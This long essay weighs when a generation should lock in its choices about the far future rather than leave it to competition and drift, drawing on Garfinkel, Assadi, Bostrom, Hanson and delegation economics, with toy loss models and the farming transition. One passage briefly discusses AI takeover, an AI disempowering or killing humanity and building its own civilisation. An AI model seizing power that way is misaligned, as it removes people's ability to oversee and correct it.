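# When a generation's choices are better than the future that would come by default, and what this means for locking decisions in

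## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Writers on humanity's long-term prospects often worry that humanity could "lose control of its future". The phrase comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, where it has increasingly replaced the more specific worry that machines with the wrong goals would quickly wipe people out. Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, examined the phrase in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for debates about how to do the most good. He thought it was unclear what anyone would be losing.

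Garfinkel argues from history. Over the past ten thousand years, farming displaced foraging, states grew more complex, slavery became common and social hierarchies hardened, and nobody decided that any of this should happen. People also hardly understood the transition to the modern world, let alone chose it. Garfinkel allows that some groups, such as the early Christians, can have a fairly lasting influence. But as long as societies compete strongly, or their customs and values drift a good deal at random, he argues that no generation really gets to choose the future, which makes it odd to speak of people losing control over it.

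The comment probably dates from about 2022, because it appears in a running thread of short posts near one that Garfinkel (2022) republished as *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. This is weak evidence because such threads stay open for years, so the comment could be somewhat earlier or later.

Garfinkel offered three clearer versions of the worry. If the development of AI goes badly:

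- even the most powerful individuals may have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them;
- future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in;
- humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future, which it could have done by coordinating strongly and then locking various things in.

All of these could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. Garfinkel compares the missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed because of politics and not because of how engineers had designed the bomb.

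He added in a footnote that missing the opportunity is bad only if the generation in question would have chosen a better future than the one that would have come by default. A generation that takes control can make the future worse, which is easy to overlook because taking control sounds good in itself. If the rulers of the ancient Mediterranean had been able to coordinate and fix their institutions for all time, they would very likely have made slavery permanent, so everyone born later was lucky that they couldn't.

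One reply in the thread tried to defend the original phrase by suggesting that perhaps humanity has never controlled its future but has always had the potential to, and that AI with the wrong goals could destroy that potential. This answers the historical objection but not the point in the footnote, because the potential to choose makes the outcome better only if people would use it well. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes a similar argument about AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover bad for the long term has to judge that civilisation worse than the human-controlled one. Most people would readily make that judgement, but it is still a comparison between two futures and has to be defended.

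### A worse outcome and less freedom to choose

Another commenter objected that AI opens up possibilities that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise have decided. Garfinkel agreed, but replied that the same was true of agriculture, judged by the values of hunter-gatherers. He thinks the AI transition could even turn out much worse by present values than the farming transition did by the values of foragers. But he argued that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

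How much freedom a generation has to choose its future doesn't determine how good that future is. If the next great transition is as unchosen as the last two, its results could be dreadful even though people had no less say over them than their ancestors had over farming. A world that learned to coordinate could have more freedom to choose than any before it and still make a terrible choice. Control over the long-run future also differs from control over one's own life. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world, and Garfinkel remarks that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago. They have clearly lost control over their own lives, however.

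Some of the disagreement in the thread came from the word "humanity". The commenter later noticed using it to mean the people alive today, though it can also mean the people of any given time. Suppose that people in the year 2300 freely adopt values that would horrify most people now. Humanity has lost control of its future if the word means people alive today, but has exercised that control if it includes the people of 2300. This is a problem for anyone who wants to lock decisions in to protect freedom, because a generation that fixes the future does so partly at the expense of its successors. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024), an essay on how deliberate steering might one day become the main force in history, quotes C. S. Lewis's argument that if one age really could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to its power.

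Someone who values self-government for its own sake can reasonably count a loss of freedom as one way for an outcome to be worse. But they must then weigh that loss along with everything else, and it counts against locking decisions in as well as against letting the future come by default.

### Default, competition and drift

The *default outcome* is the future that would happen if no generation deliberately fixed its course. It can still include many choices. For example, if parliaments two centuries from now abolish factory farming, one country at a time and without binding their successors, that is part of the default outcome. So the alternative to a generation's choice is everything that would otherwise happen, including the decisions of later people who may know more.

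*Competition* here means rivalry in which the practices, groups or values that gain power spread, whether or not anyone wants them to. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi says farming spread this way because farmers could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win it from foragers. Assadi excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose. Rules that make firms compete for customers or politicians compete for votes are compatible with a future that people have chosen.

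*Drift* is change in values or institutions that nobody chose and that competitive advantage does not explain. One plausible example, from a commenter on Garfinkel's thread, is that vegetarianism has for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, even though their climates and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepted the example but doubts that drift has shaped societies as much as technological and economic change have. He adds that drift could become relatively more important if selection pressures weakened.

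Assadi's own term is *evolutionary future*, meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future counts as evolutionary if it differs persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to steer. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen, as long as it falls within the range of bargains those actors might have struck. In one hypothetical case, digital minds copy and modify themselves for success at work until they have goals that hardly anyone would have wanted beforehand.

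Assadi says that his definition of an evolutionary future is not normative and that such a future might be well worth choosing. He leaves the question of how good or bad it would be for later work. Writers who think competition would permanently destroy much of the future's potential value have a separate term for that loss, *value erosion*, which comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. A chosen future is not necessarily good, because its definition refers to the *dominant* actors. A world arranged to suit a few victorious dictators would count as chosen even if everyone else hated it.

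The definitions of evolutionary and chosen futures don't settle which is better, so Garfinkel's footnote is more than a formality. The answer depends on what the default would be like and what people would choose instead, and both have to be investigated.

### Lock-in and singletons

*Lock-in* is an event after which some feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain. The adoption of the United States Constitution is a modest example, because it made Americans centuries later much more likely to live under a separation of powers.

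Lock-in is a matter of degree, because the definition includes the word "much". Suppose people today give even odds that societies a thousand years from now will permit some practice. A treaty that shifts the odds to 55 to 45 locks in very little, while one that shifts them to 99 to 1 locks in a lot, though only about that practice. An event can settle a narrow feature of the world firmly or a broad one loosely, and the effect can last a century or a million years.

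Historical examples of lasting influence tend to look weaker over longer periods. Garfinkel discussed several in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the American founders would be horrified by much of their country's present government, such as the strength of the executive branch, but still pleased that the branches remain separate. Confucius might like some aspects of modern China more than if his teaching had never caught on, although people's interpretation of it has probably changed enormously. Ancient Egypt was dominant for thousands of years, but its culture now has little influence. Garfinkel said that states seem to have some sort of half-life. If an institution's half-life were 300 years, to take an illustrative figure, it would have an even chance of lasting three centuries and roughly one chance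 in a thousand of lasting three thousand years.

Howie Lempel, the interviewer, also raised the problem that an institution may survive without doing what its founders wanted, so a generation could lock something in without achieving what it intended.

The future can become locked in without anyone choosing it. Assadi points out that if technological progress eventually stopped, no new revolution would change which practices are advantageous, and whatever competition favoured at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. People who want to keep the future open therefore cannot assume that it will stay open if everyone refrains from deciding.

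A *singleton* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A world government that could enforce a weapons ban in every country would be one example. Assadi counts world government as one of three routes by which humanity might escape an evolutionary future, along with strong coordination among many powers and a strong advantage for defenders. A singleton makes lock-in easier but is not the same as lock-in, because it could leave nearly every large question open, or lose interest and let its power lapse. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D hold that people with quite different preferences could steer the future together without a single decision-maker, if they were good enough at anticipating problems and cooperating to avoid them.

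### What the condition requires

Applying Garfinkel's condition requires a standard for "better", which his footnote does not supply. If the standard is whatever the choosing generation values, the condition is almost trivially true. People who know what they want and can get it will nearly always prefer their own choice to the default, and would go wrong only if they forecast badly or carried out their plans badly. The rulers of the ancient world would have been right, by that standard, to lock in slavery. The condition is a real test only if a generation can fail to meet the standard, such as what is in fact good, or what its members would want after much more thought and with much better information. Philosophers disagree about whether such standards exist and whether different people would arrive at the same one. But without such a standard, it is hard to say why a generation should ever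 hesitate to impose its values.

Once we have a standard for judging outcomes, one thing we need to estimate is how good the default outcome would be. The default is a range of possible futures, some shaped by competition or drift and others by the choices of later generations. The argument for taking control is stronger the worse these futures look as a whole.

The quality of the choice is hard to judge because the "relevant generation" would seldom act as one body, and whoever held power at the time would do most of the choosing. Even if they had good values, they would need to know what their decisions would lead to, and Assadi considers it highly questionable whether people can know that much about long-run consequences. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel gives the example of a well-meaning person in 1750 who somehow knew that industrialisation would matter enormously.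 That person would still have had no clear way to make the year 2000 better, and someone at the start of farming would have been even worse placed.

It also matters whether the choice would last. If a decision wears off after a few generations, something like the default follows, so the decision can do only limited good or harm. A permanent decision can do much more of either, which is why people find lock-in attractive if they are confident in their values and alarming if they are not.

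The remaining consideration is what a generation could lose by waiting. Passing up the chance to choose may do little harm if the chance will come again and later generations will be wiser, but it could do great harm if the chance won't return. One commenter on Garfinkel's thread suggested that AI is humanity's first and last opportunity of this sort. Waiting can do harm even when the opportunity does return. Assadi notes that competition may meanwhile change what the competitors value, and so shape the values that guide the eventual choice.

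## A formula for when choosing now beats leaving things open

To apply Garfinkel's condition, a generation has to compare how far its own choice and the default would each be from the ideal. The ideal could come from the present generation's values, from the values of the people who will live in that future, or from an impartial standard that neither group sets.

### Three yardsticks

As already explained, lock-in wins almost automatically when judged by present values, but some writers defend this standard on principle. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* treats it as an axiom that the future has moral worth only if people today would find it recognisable. It argues that our judgements about good and bad outcomes become less certain as civilisations move away from ordinary human beings, until our ethical views no longer apply to them at all. This requirement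 is milder than it may seem, because it rules out only unrecognisable futures and leaves open the choice among very different societies that could all be recognisably human.

"Present values" is also less definite than it sounds. On the simplest kind of moral subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for you if and only if you prefer it. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people's preferences conflict, partly because each person cares more about avoiding their own starvation than about preventing other people's, so the future can't move towards everyone's preferences at once. In practice, the standard would be the values of whoever made the choice.

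The default future usually looks better when judged by the values of the people living in it, because the competition and drift that produce a future also shape those values. The same applies to us. Forethought notes that it is trivial that values have historically moved towards modern values, and we would probably approve of the trend wherever it had led. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes an extreme case in which people engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that mediocre circumstances satisfy them completely and they would give their future the highest rating.

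But a successful lock-in could get the highest score in the same way. If the ancient world had made slavery permanent, it might also have raised nearly everyone to think slavery natural. This measure gives a high score to any future that people have adapted to, so it cannot rank two futures whose inhabitants are each content with their own.

An impartial standard avoids both problems but is harder to specify. Moral realists think there are facts about what is good that hold whatever anyone believes. Others would appeal to what people would want after ideal reflection. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct view is probably further from what people want now, so a realist should expect today's choosers to miss the ideal by more. On subjectivism, it argues, the gap is smaller but different people's ideals are less likely to coincide, so a subjectivist has to say whose ideal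 counts. The model below assumes an impartial ideal.

### Building the model

We can represent a feature of society, such as how much weight the law gives to animal welfare, as a position on a line. The ideal is a point on that line, and the loss from missing it is the square of the distance, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. Economists often use squared loss because it keeps the algebra simple, but it also assumes that small errors hardly matter and large ones matter a great deal.

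The choosers can miss the ideal for two reasons. They may be biased in a particular direction, perhaps because the choice suits them, and they may also be unsure where the ideal is. The bias is *a*, and the variance of the error caused by uncertainty is σ². The average of a squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, so a locked-in choice has an expected loss of a² + σ².

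The default's loss has the same structure. Competition displaces it from the ideal by a distance *d*, which would be large in the sort of evolutionary future that Assadi describes. Drift then scatters it. If drift takes independent steps, each adding variance *v* per century, the variance after *t* centuries is *vt*. The default's expected loss is d² + vt, and locking in is better when

a² + σ² < d² + vt.

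Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 1 and σ² = 4, so the locked-in choice loses 5. Suppose also that d = 1 and drift adds 0.5 per century. The default then loses 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 after five centuries, 1 + 4 = 5 after eight, the same as the locked-in choice, and 1 + 5 = 6 after ten.

That figure comes from comparing the two futures at a single date. Someone who cares equally about every century along the way should add up the losses instead. Over *T* centuries, the locked-in choice loses 5T in total and the default loses T + T²/4. The default stays ahead for much longer on this measure, until the totals are equal at sixteen centuries, because its smaller early losses offset its larger later ones.

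Both break-even dates are early on a timescale of millions of years. If drift accumulates without limit, lock-in always becomes better than leaving things open eventually, however ignorant the choosers are. Choosers with σ² = 100 would be extremely unsure of the ideal, yet with the other numbers unchanged they would break even after 200 centuries, or 20,000 years. This result is suspicious and depends heavily on the assumption that nothing ever pulls values back.

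Suppose instead that values tend to return to a centre, perhaps because human nature limits how far they can move from it. Drift still adds 0.5 of variance each century, but the pull towards the centre also halves the existing variance. The variance is then 0.5 after one century, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it levels off at 1. The default never loses more than 2, so a locked-in choice that loses 5 is always worse. Lock-in could be better in the long run only if competition displaced the default by more than 2 or the choosers were much better informed. Whether lock-in is better in the long run therefore depends much more on whether drift levels off than on how fast it starts, and the evidence on whether it levels off is mixed.

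In this example, the choosers' ignorance also matters more than their bias. Halving the bias from 1 to 0.5 reduces their loss from 5 to 4.25, while halving the typical size of their uncertain error from 2 to 1 reduces the loss from 5 to 2. This needn't hold for real choosers, some of whom may know what would be good but prefer something else.

The model favors the default by counting present uncertainty about the ideal only against the locked-in choice. This amounts to assuming that later people would find the ideal if competition and drift did not interfere. If they resolved only half of that uncertainty, the other half, a variance of 2, would count against the default, and the break-even point would fall from eight centuries to four. If they resolved none of it, the default would start out equal to the locked-in choice and immediately become worse. The term σ² is therefore better read as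 the uncertainty that later people would resolve and the present generation cannot.

The result of the comparison can also vary between features of society. A generation might be nearly certain that slavery is wrong but have very little idea how many people there should ideally be. If a = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25 for the first issue, fixing it gives a loss of 0.5, which beats a default with d = 1 from the start. The same generation could sensibly leave population size open. Squared losses on separate issues add up, so the model allows a generation to fix some issues and leave others open.

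The choice of yardstick determines which terms drop out of the model. If we judge by present values, a is zero and σ² covers only mistakes in forecasting or execution, so the left side of the inequality nearly vanishes. If we judge by the values of people who have adapted to the default, the ideal moves with competition and drift, so the right side vanishes. Both sides matter only if the ideal stays fixed while the people judging it change.

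### Leaving the decision to people who know more

Economists have studied a similar problem, called delegation, since the 1970s. A principal, such as the head of a firm, can settle a matter herself or leave it to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more but wants something slightly different. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the classical version to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. The principal can use the agent's information only by giving him discretion, and he can use that discretion to move the decision toward what he wants. When a generation makes decisions about the far future, it is the principal and everyone who comes later is the agent.

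Holmström's best-known treatment is *On The Theory of Delegation*. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) restate its standard example in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can see where it lies and the principal can't, but the agent always prefers a decision higher by *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the one they prefer.

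A principal who fixes the decision in advance minimizes her expected loss by choosing ½. That loss is the variance of the right answer, 1/12 or about 0.083. If she lets the agent decide, he always overshoots by b and she loses b², so delegating is better when b is below about 0.29. This is the earlier inequality without the choosers' bias and the drift, which leaves a comparison between σ² and d².

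But Holmström's principal has a third option, which is to let the agent choose anything up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − b, so it falls as the agent's bias, b, grows. If b is 0.25, the principal loses 0.083 by fixing the decision and 0.063 by letting the agent choose freely. With the ceiling, she loses about 0.042, half as much as by fixing the decision. Once b exceeds ½, she gains nothing by delegating.

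Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision with asking the agent for advice and then deciding. Dessein shows that the principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The present generation is worse placed than this principal because it can't ask people in the year 3000 for advice. Since a principal can always ignore advice, deciding with it is worth at least as much as deciding without it. So whenever delegation beats asking for advice, it also beats fixing the decision without advice. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto over the agent usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

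All of this assumes that the principal knows how likely each circumstance is, which is hard to believe of anyone planning for the next thousand years. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. A fixed decision at ½ can now lose as much as ¼, because the right answer might be 0 or 1, while full delegation still loses b². Among rules that involve no randomness, full delegation is best if b is at most ½, and a fixed decision is best if b is larger. The cut-off is the same as in Holmström's example, but when b is below it, a ceiling no longer reduces the principal's loss, because any non-random rule that lets the agent respond to circumstances exposes her to his full bias in some of them.

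Randomness can improve on both. If b is ½, the principal can fix the decision at ¼ with probability one third and otherwise let the agent choose anything from ½ to 1. Her worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the best possible rule lowers it to about 0.17. Instead of drawing a constitution by lot, a generation could get much the same effect by fixing matters in a third of the world's regions and leaving the rest more discretion, if losses in separate regions add up. He and colleagues also find that their best rule stays best when the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias. At best, a generation would probably know only such a limit on how far competition will have shifted its descendants.

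Descendants who know more are not always better trustees, because extra knowledge also helps them pursue their own aims. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the agent's bias is moderate, the principal can do better with an agent who cannot tell certain situations apart than with a full expert who has the same bias. But knowledge may depend on having the power to use it. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out ignorant and has to work to find out what is best, and he gains little from this work if he controls little. By the same reasoning, people who inherit a world in which everything important is already fixed would have less reason to work out what is good.

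The closest model for one generation binding another may be one about a single person. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies someone who expects to learn more about their own needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and commitment conflicts with flexibility only because nobody else can observe those needs. If outsiders could verify them, the paper explains, the person could sign a contract that covered every case and escape temptation without giving up anything. A generation can't write such a contract, because it doesn't know what its successors will discover. Amador and colleagues suggest that their analysis also applies to a "paternalistic" planner, such as one who sets a minimum amount of schooling.

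The analogy has limits. An employer can usually rely on the rules holding while the agent acts, but a generation has to make its rules outlast it. The agent's bias is also stable in most of these models, while drift makes people's preferences harder to predict the further they are in the future. Adding drift turns b² into d² + vt, so a generation that rightly trusts its grandchildren may have less reason to trust people forty generations on. The results also depend on the kind of decision. Dessein found that delegating is better than asking for advice when bias is small, but he derived this for decisions that can vary by degrees. *Accept or Reject* finds that it does not carry over to yes-or-no choices. Some of the largest choices about the future, such as whether to settle other star systems at all, may be closer to yes or no.

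### When only near-perfect futures are worth much

Squared loss favors caution. A certain miss of 2 gives a loss of 4, and spreading the outcomes around the same average miss can only raise the expected loss. Caution makes sense if a slightly flawed future is nearly as good as a perfect one. But if only near-perfect futures are worth much, a future that misses by 2 is worth almost as little as one that misses by 5, so there is little to lose by taking a gamble that might land near the ideal.

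Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using such gambles. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future humanity could realistically reach. A guaranteed future is worth less than ½ if a coin toss between that best future and extinction would be better. They think many futures that sound wonderful would be worth less than ½.

Their toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, a low score on any one of them makes the total low. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth just 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

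In the earlier comparison, suppose that a future has full value if it lands within half a unit of the ideal and no value otherwise, and that errors follow a bell curve. A future that is certain to miss by 2 is then worthless. If the outcome instead varies around that miss with a standard deviation of 2, it has a 12 percent chance of full value, even though its expected squared loss doubles from 4 to 8. The table below applies both measures to the earlier illustration and to two new cases.

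| Future | Expected squared loss | Chance of landing within 0.5 of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in choice (a = 1, σ² = 4) | 5 | 17% |
| Default after five centuries (d = 1, drift variance 2.5) | 3.5 | 20% |
| Default after ten centuries (d = 1, drift variance 5) | 6 | 16% |
| Default if drift levels off (d = 1, drift variance 1) | 2 | 24% |
| Choice by confident but biased people (a = 1.5, σ² = 0.25) | 2.5 | 2% |
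| Default that competition largely determines (d = 2, drift variance 0.25) | 4.25 | 0.1% |

The original four cases keep their order under a narrow target, because their average miss is the same and they differ only in how widely they scatter. The two new cases change rank. The confident choosers easily beat the ten-century default by squared loss, but they almost never hit a narrow target because they are confident and wrong, while the drifting default hits it about one time in six. In the last row, competition reliably pushes the world to one particular wrong place. This default still beats the original locked-in choice by squared loss, but even poorly informed choosers do far better than it under a narrow target.

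A narrow target therefore makes a predictable miss much worse than an unpredictable one, whoever or whatever causes it, but doesn't in itself favour lock-in or openness. Adding scatter helps until its standard deviation roughly matches the average miss, and hurts after that.

Scatter alone is unlikely to hit a narrow target. If five independent features all had to come out right, the ten-century default would succeed about once in 9,000 tries and the original locked-in choice about once in 6,000, which are both poor odds. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal will fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. It also compares humanity to a ship looking for a small island, which has a better chance if the crew can send out scouting boats. In this model, variety is worth most when some of the people exploring are trying to find the ideal and the rest will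 let them act on what they find, perhaps through trade. The view that the best futures are such a narrow target is a disputed claim about value, and it needs its own defence.

The payoff might fall less steeply with distance from the ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. On a view they call easygoing, this utopia achieves most of the possible value, and squared loss would be roughly right near the ideal. On a view where value grows in proportion to the resources put to the best use, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the view. A small fraction of the best possible future can still be splendid. In the *Better Futures discussion thread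 with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might be worth no more.

The shape of the payoff also matters in delegation theory. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) considers a principal who doesn't know what the agent wants. If outcomes far from what she wants hurt her disproportionately, her best rule is a single ceiling for every type of agent. Otherwise, she does better to offer different terms of discretion and let agents choose among them.

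The argument for scatter also assumes that a failed future is worth nothing at worst. A future with suffering on an enormous scale could be far worse than that. Forethought notes that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and that on some of them value has an upper limit but no meaningful lower limit. Someone who holds such a view should worry a great deal about distant misses even if the target is narrow, and would have reason to accept a safe but mediocre lock-in that a more optimistic risk-taker would refuse.

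## What competition makes of the future, and whether it favours good values

Farming is Assadi's main example of a change that competition brought about and almost nobody would have chosen. It is a useful test of Garfinkel's condition because we know what happened over the next ten thousand years.

### How farming displaced foraging

Farmers tended to win land from foragers because farming could feed more people on the same land, and Assadi argues that the losers had to leave, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming. Even a small difference in growth rates would have been enough to cause this. If the number of farmers grows by 0.1 percent a year while the number of foragers stays constant, after 5,000 years there are about 150 times as many farmers as at the start.

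Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers they replaced. Malnutrition and disease in childhood can stunt growth, so researchers compare skeletons from before and after farming reached a region. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* traces this finding to the 1980s, when researchers linked farming to shorter adults and more bone disease. Later studies have largely confirmed it. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The usual explanation is that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine and caught more infections because they lived in settled villages.

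*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) estimated height, body mass and limb proportions from the skeletons of 407 adult foragers and farmers in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took some 6,000 years to recover. In South Asia, according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, teeth from the period when farming emerged have enamel defects, which form when something interrupts a child's growth. In some regions, though, height stayed the same or rose, and some of the less clear-cut cases involve a move to wet-rice farming.

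People can become shorter without becoming less healthy. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used more than 500,000 genetic variants to predict the height of ancient Europeans. It found that hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that predicted height fell sharply with the transition to farming. Some of the fall in Europe may therefore reflect a change in ancestry rather than worse childhoods, though ancestry is a less natural explanation for bone disease or damaged enamel. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* raises another possibility for the central Mediterranean, which is that early farmers' bodies put less energy into growth and more into reproduction. Farmers there were smaller, but they had children closer together and their population grew. This explanation is hardly reassuring, because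 it would mean that what helped farming spread also left individual farmers smaller.

Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life, though he admits in the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that no forager left memoirs to confirm this. If foragers had permanently banned farming, they would have been right by their own values, and an impartial observer might well have agreed for most of the next ten thousand years. But the ban would have prevented nearly everything farming later made possible, including modern wealth and long lives.

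Whether the ban would have been a mistake depends on how long modern prosperity lasts. Suppose that each of a hundred centuries of early farming was one unit worse than foraging, and that each modern century is ten units better. Ignoring differences in population, farming makes up for the earlier harm after ten modern centuries, and we have had about two so far. The ban would have been a terrible mistake if prosperity lasts a thousand centuries, but the foragers would have been right to refuse farming if it ends soon, even when we fully count the benefits of modern life.

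### Why prosperity might not last

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) criticises the "Panglossian" view that past progress gives us good grounds to expect biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable. One objection is that the record may mislead us. Even if life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, every observer would live on a planet with a long record of success, so the record can't show that success was likely. This objection has less force for the past few centuries, because people in a poor farming society could also have wondered where history was heading.

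Bostrom's main objection is that even a reliable trend can end when conditions change. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. He says populations have lagged behind because most people don't want as many children as they could support, and because children take years to grow up. These reasons need not apply to *uploads*, detailed computer copies of human brains. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every month while the economy grew by 3 percent a year, there would be 4,096 uploads for each original after one year, and average income would be about one four-thousandth of what it had been. In practice, Bostrom expects scarcity to stop the copying once incomes fall to roughly subsistence level.

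In the interview, Assadi adds that there is probably a best way to do most tasks under fixed laws of nature, so growth from better technology must eventually slow down. He is less sure that population would keep rising. Groups with very high fertility, such as the Amish, might eventually make up most of humanity, but he considers the question open and recommends a paper that disputes this. The argument is stronger for digital minds because only a few of them would have to want copies.

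Bostrom describes two ways in which competition among such minds could go wrong. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads can buy mental abilities as services. An upload that hires an arithmetic program no longer needs to know arithmetic. It may then hire a program to put its thoughts into words, and another to make decisions about its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. The result could be an economy of intricate and highly intelligent structures in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom considers this a disaster because nobody would be there to benefit from the economy's great wealth, though he wouldn't mind if conscious machines replaced biological humans.

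This scenario depends on human-like minds being an inefficient way to bundle abilities. Bostrom accepts that they may be efficient, since the parts of a mind that handle mathematics, language and decisions may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to count on this.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy love, games, art and friendship partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest workers might do nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

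Nature contains a lot of apparently useless display, such as the peacock's tail, which shows that its owner is fit enough to grow and carry it. Play and art might survive for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Much natural display serves to attract mates, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. They could also prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

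People who value enjoyment could survive but end up with a small share of resources. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 1 percent a year while the other spends more on pleasure and grows by 0.9 percent. After 3,000 years the second group is far richer than when it started, but it owns only about a twentieth as much as the first. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of how much the faster group has used for worse purposes. Someone who thinks a modest number of good lives captures most of the possible value would find it much easier to accept.

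Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value enjoyment could protect it by spending their own money on it. Powerful competitors might rob them or get governments to pass unfair laws. Some of their descendants might lose the taste for enjoyment, without an equal number of converts to replace them. And even if everyone wanted lives of enjoyment to exist in the far future, each person might leave it to others to pay for them.

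He does not claim that either scenario is the default outcome. If one of them is, he thinks only a singleton could prevent it, but he warns that a singleton could bring permanent oppression. He also doubts that the less efficient side must disappear in an open conflict. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can form alliances, so some of those who value enjoyment might secure permanent protection by joining the winning side.

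### Burning resources to expand

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models competition to settle space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch ships, which he calls seeds, towards other stars. Nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems, so they go to whoever arrives first. The colonists start with varied values, and each colony acts independently. Hanson argues that, after enough time, the colonists at the front will be those who travel at the highest sustainable average speed, since the others will have fallen behind.

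Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and on average one in *A* survives the journey. Each colony then founds an average of *N*/*A* new ones. At the very front, this ratio has to be 1. If it were 2, some colonies could launch sooner with half as many seeds, still replace themselves and pull ahead of the rest. Competition for speed therefore uses up any surplus, and a colony might launch a million seeds to found a single successor.

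The colonists would also devote a great deal of resources to making their ships sturdier. If the danger per light year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are therefore worth as much as a million that can get twice as far, or a thousand that can get four times as far.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If colonists who fall behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. But whatever grows too slowly to help the front would remain, and a slower wave of colonists with different values might use it. If that wave travelled at 79 percent of the first one's speed, it would cover about half as much volume in the same time.

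The model leaves out coordination among colonies and changes in what colonists want, and Hanson says both deserve study. Coordination would be hard to introduce once the race had begun. In a mailing-list message from the same year, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of a slower, law-abiding wave rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) later argued that the mix of careful and rapacious colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

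Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, is more optimistic about waste. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas probes that fly directly to distant galaxies would pass through far fewer. Sandberg also finds that each gain in speed takes more and more resources as probes approach the speed of light. If a civilisation builds probes from a fraction *f* of its resources and burns the rest to launch them, they travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Burning 40 percent gives 80 percent of light speed, and burning 90 percent gives 99.5 percent. Dust collisions and radiation probably set a limit beyond which burning more achieves little, and a civilisation could reach that limit using a very small part of what it could eventually settle.

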